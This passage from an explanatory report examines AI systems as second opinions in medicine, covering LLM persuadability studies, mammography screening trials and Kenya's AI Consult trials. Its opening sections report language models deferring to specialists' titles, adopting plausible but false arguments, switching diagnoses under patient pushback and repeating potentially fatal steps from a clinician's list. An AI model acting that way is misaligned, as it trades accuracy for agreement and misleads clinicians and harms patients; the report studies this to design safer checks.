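When the clinician's list included the correct diagnosis, the models named it 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of that gain probably came from copying the list. When the list omitted the correct diagnosis, the models named it 5.4 points less often. GPT-4o, an older model, fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. Models that reasoned more before answering tended to have smaller drops, though this was not true of every model family.

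Even a model that keeps its diagnosis when shown a misleading list may endorse a dangerous plan. The lists also contained potentially harmful next steps that an inexperienced clinician might propose. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that expert reviewers thought could lead to death. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, repeated 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%.

The researchers found two ways to reduce this. One was to run the same question 20 times and keep only the steps that appeared in more than half of the answers. Across all the models, this lowered the rate at which they repeated potentially fatal steps from 32% to 5%. The other was to tell the model that the clinician was unsure. In the three models they tested, this recovered the accuracy lost to misleading lists and kept the benefit of good ones. A doctor can do the same by presenting her diagnosis as one possibility among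 several, although leaving it out is safer.

Who gives the first opinion also affects the AI's answer. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, gave three models 308 multiple-choice questions on clinical cases, each with an answer they attributed to a clinician. When that answer differed from GPT-4o's own, the model adopted it 2.0% of the time if it was attributed to a medical student and 12.8% of the time if it was attributed to a specialist. For Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, the figures were 3.5% and 14.4%. The third model, Qwen3.7-plus, varied less.

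A specialist who wants a check on her judgement has already allowed for her own expertise. Her seniority is some evidence that she is right, but if the system also defers to it, it counts the same evidence twice, and the most senior doctors get the least independent check.

Reasons had a much larger effect than titles. The researchers took questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, told the model it was wrong, and proposed a wrong answer. It switched to that answer in 1% of cases when they gave no argument, and in 31% when they gave a plausible but false one. When GPT-4o had started with a wrong answer, it switched to the right one in 94% of cases when they gave a valid argument for it, and in 20% when they gave no argument.

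The researchers had asked GPT-4o itself to write the false arguments. These were probably more polished than what a busy doctor would type, so a real doctor's mistaken reasoning might persuade GPT-4o less often.

The timing of the argument may matter too. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found that models reasoned more about fabricated evidence when it came after their first answer than when it was part of the opening question. This gives the professional a reason to get the model's answer before offering any view, although longer reasoning does not guarantee a better conclusion.

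Arguing with the model afterwards has its own risks. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested how nine models responded to simulated patients' mistaken beliefs in three-turn conversations. Most changes of diagnosis happened only after the patient pushed back. In one set of conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis 41.5% of the time but adopted the patient's belief only 15.7% of the time; the other changes were to a different diagnosis. The study simulated patients rather than clinicians, but its results suggest that pushback can change a model's answer even when the model does not adopt the alternative proposed.

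### Keeping the two opinions independent

The simplest way to keep the professional and the AI from influencing each other is for each to answer without seeing the other's opinion. The professional records her judgement. The system receives only the facts of the case, in a new conversation, and the software stores its answer. The professional then sees both answers side by side and makes her decision.

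Everett and colleagues' system was meant to keep the model's analysis independent of the physician's, but it gave the model the physician's answers at the start and relied on an instruction to keep the two separate. Software can instead withhold the physician's answers until the model has finished. A doctor using an ordinary chatbot can do the same by asking for a diagnosis before mentioning her own.

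A professional's description of a case can still reveal her opinion. A doctor who suspects pneumonia may write about the patient's cough and fever and leave out a swollen leg that would suggest a blood clot. This could not happen in the trial because the physicians all pasted in the same prepared text. In a clinic, giving the system the original notes and test results rather than the doctor's summary would help.

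Discussion is still useful after both answers are recorded, because it can correct mistakes on either side. But if the system switches to the professional's answer during the discussion, its agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right than agreement at the start would have been. In the earlier X-ray example with independent errors, the radiologist was right 80% of the time overall, but only 41% of the time when the system disagreed. Suppose she argues her case after a disagreement, and the system switches to her answer 94% of the time if she is right and 31% if she is wrong, as GPT-4o did with the exam questions.

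If the system switches to the doctor's answer, her chance of being right rises to 68%, still below the 80% she started with. If she mistook this for ordinary agreement, she would put her chance at 96%. If the system keeps its own answer, her chance falls to about 6%. The exam figures will not apply exactly to X-rays, but a doctor who persuades a system to change its answer should end up less sure than if she had never asked.

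Independence alone does not make a second opinion useful. The veterinary radiologists who committed to an answer first had a fully independent second opinion, since the program was given only the X-rays, not their answers, but they mostly ignored it. Fogliato and colleagues suggest two remedies for disagreements about serious findings on which the program is confident. Radiologists could write down why they disagree, or a second radiologist could look at the image. Either would add work, but only in a small share of cases.

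Having the professional answer first also takes time. In the physicians' trial, the average case took 631 seconds in the AI-first group and 688 in the AI-second group, a difference that could be due to chance. But six AI-second physicians had not followed the instructions, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers. Without them, the AI-second average was 723 seconds, 92 seconds longer than the AI-first average. Leaving people out after a trial makes the groups less comparable, but this figure may be closer to the extra time needed to do every step.

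At that rate, a doctor with 20 such cases a day would spend about half an hour more than if she consulted the system first. These were difficult cases that took more than ten minutes each, and she would not need a second opinion on every patient. The system can also prepare its answer while she works, so she would spend the extra time mainly on writing down her first judgement and comparing it with the system's. She could use the full procedure only for decisions where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo.

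### Gatekeeper or second opinion

In all these arrangements, a professional judges every case. An AI system can also go first on its own and determine which patients see a specialist, a role Dai and Singh call a gatekeeper. IDx-DR, a device that examines the retina for damage caused by diabetes, often works this way in the United States, where patients with a negative result are not referred to an eye specialist. Eye-care professionals in an Australian survey strongly preferred to use AI after a consultation, partly because they feared that a gatekeeper would miss disease.

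Dai and Singh built a mathematical model to compare the two roles. It includes the patient's risk of disease, the sensitivity and specificity of the specialist and the system, and the costs of a missed diagnosis and an unnecessary treatment. It also includes a rule for what the specialist does when the two diagnoses conflict.

Suppose the system reports disease and the specialist finds none. Either the patient is ill and the specialist missed it, which has probability p(1 − a), or the patient is healthy and the system raised a false alarm, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − b). Here p is the patient's risk of disease, a is the specialist's sensitivity and b is the system's specificity. The specialist always accepts the later diagnosis if it fits the more likely explanation. If it fits the less likely one, the specialist accepts it with a probability equal to the smaller of the two probabilities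 divided by the larger, and otherwise stays with the earlier diagnosis, which acts as an anchor.

In one of their examples, the specialist has a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 95%, and the system has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 62%. For a patient with a 50% risk, the specialist has an 11.5% chance of missing the condition and the system has a 19% chance of giving a false alarm. When the specialist's diagnosis is negative and the system's is positive, a false alarm is therefore the more likely explanation. The specialist's negative diagnosis always prevails if the system went first, but if the system went second, the specialist accepts its positive diagnosis 61% of the time (11.5 divided by 19).

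The table applies the model to 1,000 patients at three levels of risk. This example treats a missed diagnosis as three times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, so the weighted total in brackets counts each missed diagnosis as three and each unnecessary treatment as one. The totals are calculated from unrounded numbers.

| Patient's risk | No AI | AI as gatekeeper | AI as second opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
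| 10% | 23 missed, 45 unnecessary (114) | 25 missed, 17 unnecessary (93) | 24 missed, 39 unnecessary (110) |
| 33% | 76 missed, 34 unnecessary (261) | 84 missed, 13 unnecessary (263) | 62 missed, 85 unnecessary (270) |
| 50% | 115 missed, 25 unnecessary (370) | 127 missed, 10 unnecessary (389) | 59 missed, 119 unnecessary (296) |

When risk is low, most patients are healthy, so a gatekeeper spares many of them a specialist's false alarm and misses few extra cases. When risk is high, more patients are ill, so the extra cases a second opinion catches outweigh its extra false alarms. In this example, patients do best with the gatekeeper below a risk of about 31%, with the second opinion above about 35%, and without AI in between.

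Dai and Singh stress this last result because one might expect AI to help most when the diagnosis is most uncertain. But going without AI lowers the total cost by less than 1% for patients with a 33% risk, and this advantage disappears under other assumptions, such as when the two kinds of mistake have similar costs.

They then applied the model to records of 210 people examined for glaucoma, an eye disease, and assumed that specialists would detect only 60% of cases. If a missed case cost three times as much as an unnecessary treatment, a second opinion for everyone lowered the expected cost by 38–68% compared with no AI. If the two mistakes cost the same, a gatekeeper did better, saving 25–45%. These savings were calculated, and no patient's care changed.

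The rule for settling disagreements is the weakest part of the model. It always gives a system's warning more influence when the warning comes second, as in the 50% example. But the veterinary radiologists followed the program's flags more often when they saw them from the start, and rarely changed an answer they had already recorded. If specialists do the same, a second opinion will catch fewer missed cases and cause fewer unnecessary treatments than the model predicts.

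The model also assumes that the specialist's and the system's diagnoses are independent. That may be reasonable for software that analyzes only an image, but less so for a language model that has been given the specialist's answer. The model also assigns no cost to consultations, so it leaves out the main attraction of a gatekeeper, which is that specialists have fewer patients to see.

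## Has an AI second reader improved cancer screening?

Breast screening programmes got a second opinion on every woman long before AI systems could read mammograms (X-rays of the breast). According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two people judge each woman's images, to keep the number of missed cancers low. Studies of AI in these programmes can therefore compare it with an established human check.

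In Germany, two radiologists read each woman's four images independently. If either sees something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests such as ultrasound. British screening centres follow similar rules but call this step arbitration. Some centres arbitrate only when the two readers disagree, while others also arbitrate when both want to recall the woman.

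Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women through this process at 12 German sites (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). For every 1,000 women, about 118 had a consensus conference, 42 went on to further tests, 10 had a biopsy and 6 had cancer. Nearly two thirds of the women discussed at a conference were therefore cleared without further tests.

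An AI system can play three roles in breast cancer screening, which news headlines often conflate. It can sort mammograms into those that get one human reader and those that get two. It can replace the second reader. Or it can challenge a reading that one or both radiologists have already finished. Only the third role tests what the AI adds to a finished human judgement.

### Early computer-aided detection

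American regulators approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998. The software marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to examine. *Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) covered 43 American facilities from 1998 to 2002, seven of which used the software. Specificity fell from 90.2% after facilities introduced the software, so more healthy women had false alarms (Imaging Technology News, 2007).

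Biopsies also became more common. Ridley's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* quotes the researchers as concluding that this increase was "not clearly associated with improved detection of invasive breast cancer". In 2015, Lehman and others again found no gain in accuracy in American practice.

The main problem was the number of false marks. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) cites a British study in which the older software made an average of 1.59 false marks per woman. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, that is about 265 false marks for every woman with cancer. A radiologist who has to dismiss so many may also dismiss a true one, and each false mark she takes seriously can lead to an unnecessary recall.

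Newer systems learn from large collections of mammograms and make far fewer false marks. The Google system that Warren and colleagues tested made 0.12 false marks per woman. At the same rate of disease, that is about 20 false marks for every woman with cancer.

### Sorting mammograms

MASAI, in Sweden, was the first randomised trial of AI in a screening programme. It assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas, so it helped radiologists as they read, as well as sorting the mammograms.

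Among the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that could have been due to chance. For the whole trial, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives rates of 6.4 with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29%, with 44% less reading work. That reduction implies that nearly nine in ten women in the AI group had only one human reader.

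Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers does not prove that women benefit. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

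ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this difference as a 12% reduction. But the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had designed the trial to show that AI support was at most 20% worse than double reading, and it did show that. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75, compared with 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 and 48), though the researchers offer these counts only as a description.

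The published rates imply that screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, and that only about 11 fewer appeared between screening rounds. A later screening would probably have found some of the remaining extra cancers, and others might never have caused symptoms.

The trial's sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The researchers measured sensitivity as the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening had found, so finding a harmless cancer raises the figure as much as finding a dangerous one. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detection did not bring more false alarms.

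MASAI shows that a screening programme can use AI to reduce radiologists' work without a large rise in interval cancers. It does not show how often a radiologist who has cleared a mammogram should reconsider when an AI system disagrees, because radiologists in the AI group had the system's score and marks from the start and the trial compared entire workflows.

### Replacing the second reader

In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI system independently read the same mammograms. Every mammogram that any of the three flagged went to a consensus discussion, so the researchers could compare different pairs of readers on the same women. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist and the AI system detected 261 cancers, while the two radiologists detected 250.

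Warren and colleagues tested the same substitution on old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London screening centres. They kept the original first reader's decisions and compared the results of pairing them with the original second reader's decisions and with those of Google's system. Where a centre's rules called for arbitration, pairs drawn from 22 readers reviewed the images and made a joint decision. These decisions did not affect the women's care.

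After arbitration, reading with the AI system had a sensitivity of 49.2% and a specificity of 96.8%, compared with 48.0% and 96.5% for two human readers. Sensitivity looks low because the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screening rounds or at the next screening three years later, and readers could not have seen many of these at the time.

Replacing the second reader with AI cut the number of human readings by 46%, but arbitrations rose from 3,449 to 5,283. Assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, Warren and colleagues estimated that the centres would save 36% and 44% of their reading time. The results support using AI as a substitute when radiologists are scarce. They are weaker evidence for its value as a check on two radiologists, because here the AI replaces one of them.

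### Challenging a completed reading

The PRAIM study by Eisemann and colleagues included a check called a safety net. A radiologist first judged a mammogram without any marks from the AI system. If she cleared one that the system had rated highly suspicious, an alert showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. She could accept or reject the warning.

Among 260,739 women whose mammograms at least one radiologist read with the software, it rated the mammograms of 3,959 suspicious enough for an alert. It displayed the alert only if the radiologist had cleared the mammogram, which happened in 2,233 cases. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the displayed alerts (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About one displayed alert in 11 led to a diagnosis, a far higher share than with the old detection software.

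Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. That is probably too strong, because two radiologists read each mammogram. If one missed a cancer, the other could still have referred the case to the consensus conference.

The system also labelled mammograms as normal when it predicted with confidence that they showed no cancer, and radiologists could see these labels before reading. Radiologists still sent 8,032 women whose mammograms had this label to a consensus conference. This led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses, so about 1% of these recalls found cancer, compared with 38% of the recalls that followed an accepted alert. But if radiologists had left all mammograms with this label unread, they would have missed these 20 cancers.

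Across the whole study, the estimated detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recall rates were about the same. This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because radiologists chose which mammograms to read with the software. Some used it to read the mammograms labelled normal, then switched to another program for the rest. This left more of the cancers in the comparison group, and the researchers had to change their planned analysis to correct for this.

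Before the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so the correction more than doubled the gap. Eisemann and colleagues repeated the analysis in several other ways and got similar results, but a statistical correction cannot guarantee that the two groups were alike in every other respect.

The additional cancers included about 0.6 cases per 1,000 women of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some but not all of these cases would become invasive, so detecting them may spare some women later disease while giving others treatment they didn't need. The increase in invasive cancers, taken separately, could have been due to chance.

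The effect of an AI system's challenge is easier to see if both radiologists finish their readings before it is raised. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes this arrangement at four Hungarian clinics. Two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, and a third settled any disagreement. If the radiologists decided not to recall the woman but the AI system found her mammogram suspicious, another experienced radiologist reviewed it with the system's marks.

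The clinics began with a pilot at one site, where a senior radiologist reviewed 396 such mammograms and recalled six women, all of whom had cancer. In an extended pilot that included these women, three radiologists reviewed every case, and the challenges found 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women screened. In routine use, one radiologist reviewed each case and the system used a stricter threshold, and the challenges found 0.7 extra cancers per 1,000.

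de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, tested the same kind of challenge in Aberdeen. Double reading had found cancer in 106 of 10,889 women, and the AI system's objections led to 11 more diagnoses. In four of those 11 cases, human arbitrators had already considered the mammogram and decided against a recall. The study's widely applicable-sounding figure of up to 31% less work comes from a simulation that also used AI to replace some second readings. The challenges alone increased work by 6%.

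In a German study, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added an AI system that read independently of the two radiologists and could send cases to their consensus conference. The table shows what the four arrangements added:

| Arrangement | Women screened | Cases the AI added for review | Extra recalls | Extra cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
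| German alert to a single reader (PRAIM) | 260,739 | 2,233 | 541 | 204 |
| Hungarian clinics, routine use | 15,953 | 1,186 | 48 | 11 |
| Aberdeen | 10,889 | 1,345 | 55 | 11 |
| German third reader | 15,356 | 861 | 149 | 10 |

The challenges found 0.7 to 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 women in all four settings, but the number of reviews needed to find each one varied widely. The Hungarian reviewers looked at 108 mammograms for every extra cancer, close to the rate of false alarms in the earlier calculation for a rare disease. The PRAIM alert needed only 11 reviews per cancer, but its designers set it to flag just 1.5% of mammograms, and its total may include cancers the second radiologist would have caught.

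The choice of threshold can therefore determine whether the check is useful or tiresome. Ng and colleagues calculated that, during routine use, a stricter setting would have sent 457 mammograms for review instead of 1,186 and still caught 10 of the 11 extra cancers. In Aberdeen, reviewers settled 63% of challenges within 30 seconds, so reviewing even a large number may take less time than one would expect.

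The extra cancers that the AI system found in Lehnen and colleagues' study were not the most dangerous tumours. Nine of the ten were invasive, but all nine were of a type that usually grows slowly. The system also failed to flag 13 cancers that radiologists found, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative.

A more accurate system will not necessarily be better at finding the cancers that radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had already found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, stayed at about 45%.

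None of these studies has shown that having an AI system challenge a completed reading reduces interval cancers or deaths. The researchers in PRAIM and the Hungarian and Aberdeen studies included employees of the companies that made the systems, although the Aberdeen team did its analysis separately from the company.

### When people overrule a correct warning

An AI system's warning can help only if someone acts on it, and radiologists reject some correct warnings in screening. In the earlier mammogram experiment, by contrast, radiologists often accepted wrong grades from an AI system.

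In Warren and colleagues' study, the first reader or the AI system recalled 34% of the women whose cancer was found at the next screening round, but only 8% were still due for recall after arbitration. For interval cancers, the share fell from 32% to 9%. Arbitration removed most of the AI system's apparent advantage in finding cancers early.

Altogether, the arbitrators overruled the system's recall of 93 women who had cancer or later developed it, and 2,307 of its 3,124 recalls of women who did not. Anyone who wants arbitrators to trust the system more has to consider how many of those unnecessary recalls would then go ahead.

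Some of the 93 decisions were also more reasonable than they look. For 84 of the women, the researchers knew where the cancer was or later appeared. The system correctly marked at least one cancer in 48 of these women, but marked only the wrong places in the other 36. An arbitrator who sees nothing wrong at the marked spot has good reason to reject the recall, even if the woman turns out to have cancer elsewhere in the breast. Because the study used old images, it also can't show whether further tests would have found the cancers at that stage.

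False marks may have distracted the arbitrators from the true ones. The 93 cases averaged 1.27 false marks per woman, compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer. Earlier mammograms also seem to have influenced decisions. They were available for 75% of the overruled cases but only about half of all arbitrations in the AI arm, and Google's system did not use them. In Aberdeen, the most common reason for dismissing a challenge, given in 54% of cases, was that the breast had not changed noticeably since an earlier mammogram.

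ScreenTrustCAD provides evidence from real recall decisions. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, counted what the consensus discussion did with mammograms that different readers had found suspicious:

| Who found the mammogram suspicious | Mammograms | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14%) | 9 |
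| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (5%) | 19 |
| Both radiologists, but not the AI | 629 | 360 (57%) | 9 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 632 | 244 (39%) | 61 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (83%) | 137 |

After discussion, women were recalled three times as often when only one radiologist had flagged them as when only the AI system had. Yet the AI system's flags led to twice as many cancer diagnoses. The contrast was sharper among women flagged by two of the three readers. About 10% had a cancer diagnosis if those two were a radiologist and the AI system, compared with about 1% if both were radiologists.

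The radiologists therefore seem to have given too much weight to each other's suspicions and too little to the AI system's warnings. But nobody knows how many of the women they cleared after discussion had cancer. They may have picked out nearly all the correct warnings, in which case recalling more women would have led mostly to false alarms. PRAIM has the same gap, because radiologists rejected 1,156 of the alerts they saw, and only two or three years of follow-up can show how many of the women concerned had cancer.

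### Results from other cancer scans

*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues) reviewed 34 experiments in which doctors judged scans with and without AI. The experiments used chest X-rays, CT and MRI rather than mammograms. In a combined analysis of 23 of the experiments, AI help raised sensitivity from 67% to 79% and specificity from 82% to 87%.

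These gains are larger than those in breast screening, where MASAI found higher sensitivity but no change in specificity. However, the reviewers had concerns about bias in 17 of the 34 studies. The experiments were also small, typically with five or six readers and about 160 images, and many did not report their methods fully.

On average, about half the patients in each experiment had cancer, compared with about 6 in 1,000 women screened. If half the patients had cancer, about 89% of the warnings from the AI system in the earlier screening calculation would be correct, but only about 5% would be correct at the screening rate. Readers in such an experiment can follow most warnings and do well, whereas screening radiologists have to reject most of them.

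Most of the experiments also separated readings with and without AI by a week to six months. Only four had readers give an answer and then revise it immediately after seeing the system's output, which is the arrangement closest to a second opinion.

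## Has an AI check improved everyday decisions in clinics and courts?

An AI check for primary care has to cover much of medicine, while one for screening radiologists has to cover only one kind of image and one kind of disease. A primary care clinician may see a feverish baby, a pregnant woman and a man with chest pain within an hour. Two large studies have tested a primary care check at clinics in and around Nairobi run by Penda Health, a Kenyan healthcare company.

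Clinical officers see most of the patients there. They spend three years in academic training and one as supervised interns, then treat people of all ages on their own, often with no senior colleague to ask.

### How AI Consult works

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe AI Consult, a program built into Penda's electronic medical records. When an officer finishes a field, such as symptoms, diagnosis or medicines, the program sends the record so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

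Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the officer can click or ignore. Red means a serious safety concern and opens a message that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer can then change the plan or keep it.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer, thought he had a cold. Then a yellow alert about his fast heartbeat prompted her to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound through her stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

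AI Consult runs in the background and alerts officers when it finds something wrong. It also shows a tick when it finds nothing wrong, which Penda added because officers kept waiting in case an alert was coming. Njeri told Michigan Public that she likes getting "that second thumbs-up or thumbs-down".

In an earlier version, officers had to press a button to ask for feedback. They did so in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda also tried checking the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The veterinary radiologists were similarly reluctant to reopen a finished case.

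### Fewer errors in the records

From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared visits to officers who had the tool with visits to officers who didn't, nearly 40,000 in all. For a random sample of 5,666 visits, 108 physicians read the records and rated the history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment. The physicians did not know which officers had the tool, or that the study concerned an AI system.

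In the main part of the study, which began in March, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply the following error rates:

| | Visits with an error, no tool | Visits with an error, AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
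| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The tool prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits, but the physicians still found an error in about half of the treatment plans.

Another group of physicians might have given different figures. The published agreement score implies that two physicians rating the same visit agreed about two thirds of the time on whether the diagnosis contained an error, and chance alone would have produced agreement more than half the time. But the physicians did not know who had the tool, so their inconsistency is more likely to have reduced the measured benefit than to have produced it.

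Penda and OpenAI both stood to gain from a good result, and 17 of the study's 18 authors worked for one of them. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and chose the physicians who rated the records.

The median visit also lasted longer with AI Consult (16.4 minutes) than without it (13.0 minutes), so an officer who sees 20 patients a day might need about an extra hour.

### Getting officers to act on the alerts

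Early in the study, officers with AI Consult often did not act on its warnings. 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, both for these officers and for those without AI Consult. Korom and colleagues could compare the two groups because the software also ran unseen for the second group and logged the alerts they would have received.

Penda then started a campaign in which respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, managers tracked who was acting on alerts, and officers with the tool learned how they ranked against the rest. The share of visits that ended in red fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. In the first month, the tool had reduced treatment errors by only 4%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

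The 13% reduction therefore reflects the combined effect of the tool, the coaching and the rankings. A clinic that only switches on the software may gain much less. Ranking officers by unresolved alerts could also push them to follow the occasional wrong alert, although Penda's safety reports during the study recorded no case where the tool's advice caused harm.

The share of visits in which a first check came back red also fell from 45% to 35% among officers with AI Consult, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues conclude that officers were learning from the tool to avoid common mistakes, which would counter any loss of skill. But the officers may partly have learned to write notes that would pass the check. By the end of the study, their typical note was 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group.

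### How much a green tick is worth

The table gives the share of visits that physicians rated as having an error, for each colour of the last check. These shares also indicate how reassured an officer should be by each colour.

| | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

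For a diagnosis with a green tick, the chance of an error fell from about a third to about a fifth. That is useful, but an officer who took the tick as confirmation would often be wrong. For tests, the colour did not help predict errors. Some of the errors under green ticks may reflect one strict physician's opinion, since the physicians often disagreed.

### A trial that followed the patients

Korom and colleagues had little information on how patients fared. In calls about a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose officers had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could have been due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the call.

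*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a more rigorous trial. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after their visit. Six Kenyan family physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, then decided whether treatment had failed. Treatment could count as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, unexpectedly needed hospital or emergency care, or was harmed by a missed diagnosis or unsuitable prescription.

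The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design, analysis or report. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But the paper's main result is an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77. This ratio divides the odds of failure with the tool by the odds without it, so a figure below 1 favours the tool. The raw counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, which favours treatment without the tool.

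The reversal can happen because the share of patients seen with the tool differed between clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at clinics like Zimmerman for other reasons, such as sicker patients, the raw totals would make the tool look responsible.

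Two invented clinics show how this works:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

In each clinic, failures are a quarter less common with the tool, but overall they are more common with it, because most patients seen with the tool attend the clinic where failures are frequent. This is called Simpson's paradox. The trial's adjustment accounts for such differences between clinics. It also accounts for differences between officers, so that a few officers with many failures don't dominate the result.

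The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with effects from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. The estimate also depends heavily on the statistical model because there were fewer than 200 failures, spread over 16 clinics and 103 officers.

Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The 23% refers to the adjusted odds of failure, and the raw count of failures was higher in the group with the AI tool. Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

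The tool had a clearer effect on the records. The family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with AI Consult for each of the diagnosis, the completeness of the notes and the treatment plan.

### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the advice in 494 as definitely safe and appropriate and in 424 as mostly so. They were neutral about 40 and considered 42 somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate.

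Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians judged the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 484 of those, the officer had followed some or all of the advice, since only 232 cases involved following none of it. The physicians evidently thought that following part of the advice was often not enough.

Bad advice can explain only a small part of this, because 918 of the 1,000 alerts were definitely or mostly sound. If the physicians were right, officers often kept or only partly corrected mistakes that the tool had correctly flagged.

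But the officers had met the patients, while the physicians had only the records. In the earlier study, one officer complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient could not keep medicine down. Others wanted the tool to suggest drugs that the clinics actually stocked. Some of the officers' responses may therefore have been more sensible than they looked in the records.

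A review of red alerts also can't show how often the tool missed a danger. In three safety reports from the earlier study, the tool had failed to suggest a safer course. In one of them, a patient in early pregnancy received a drug that is unsafe at that stage.

Acting on the software's warnings might have saved lives. In another of those reports, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another look at the child's breathing. This was early in the study, when red alerts did not display reliably, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the officer had seen them. A young adult with chest pain also died after visiting an officer without the tool. The software had logged red alerts for that patient too, but the officer could not see them.

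### Why better decisions may not show up in patients' health

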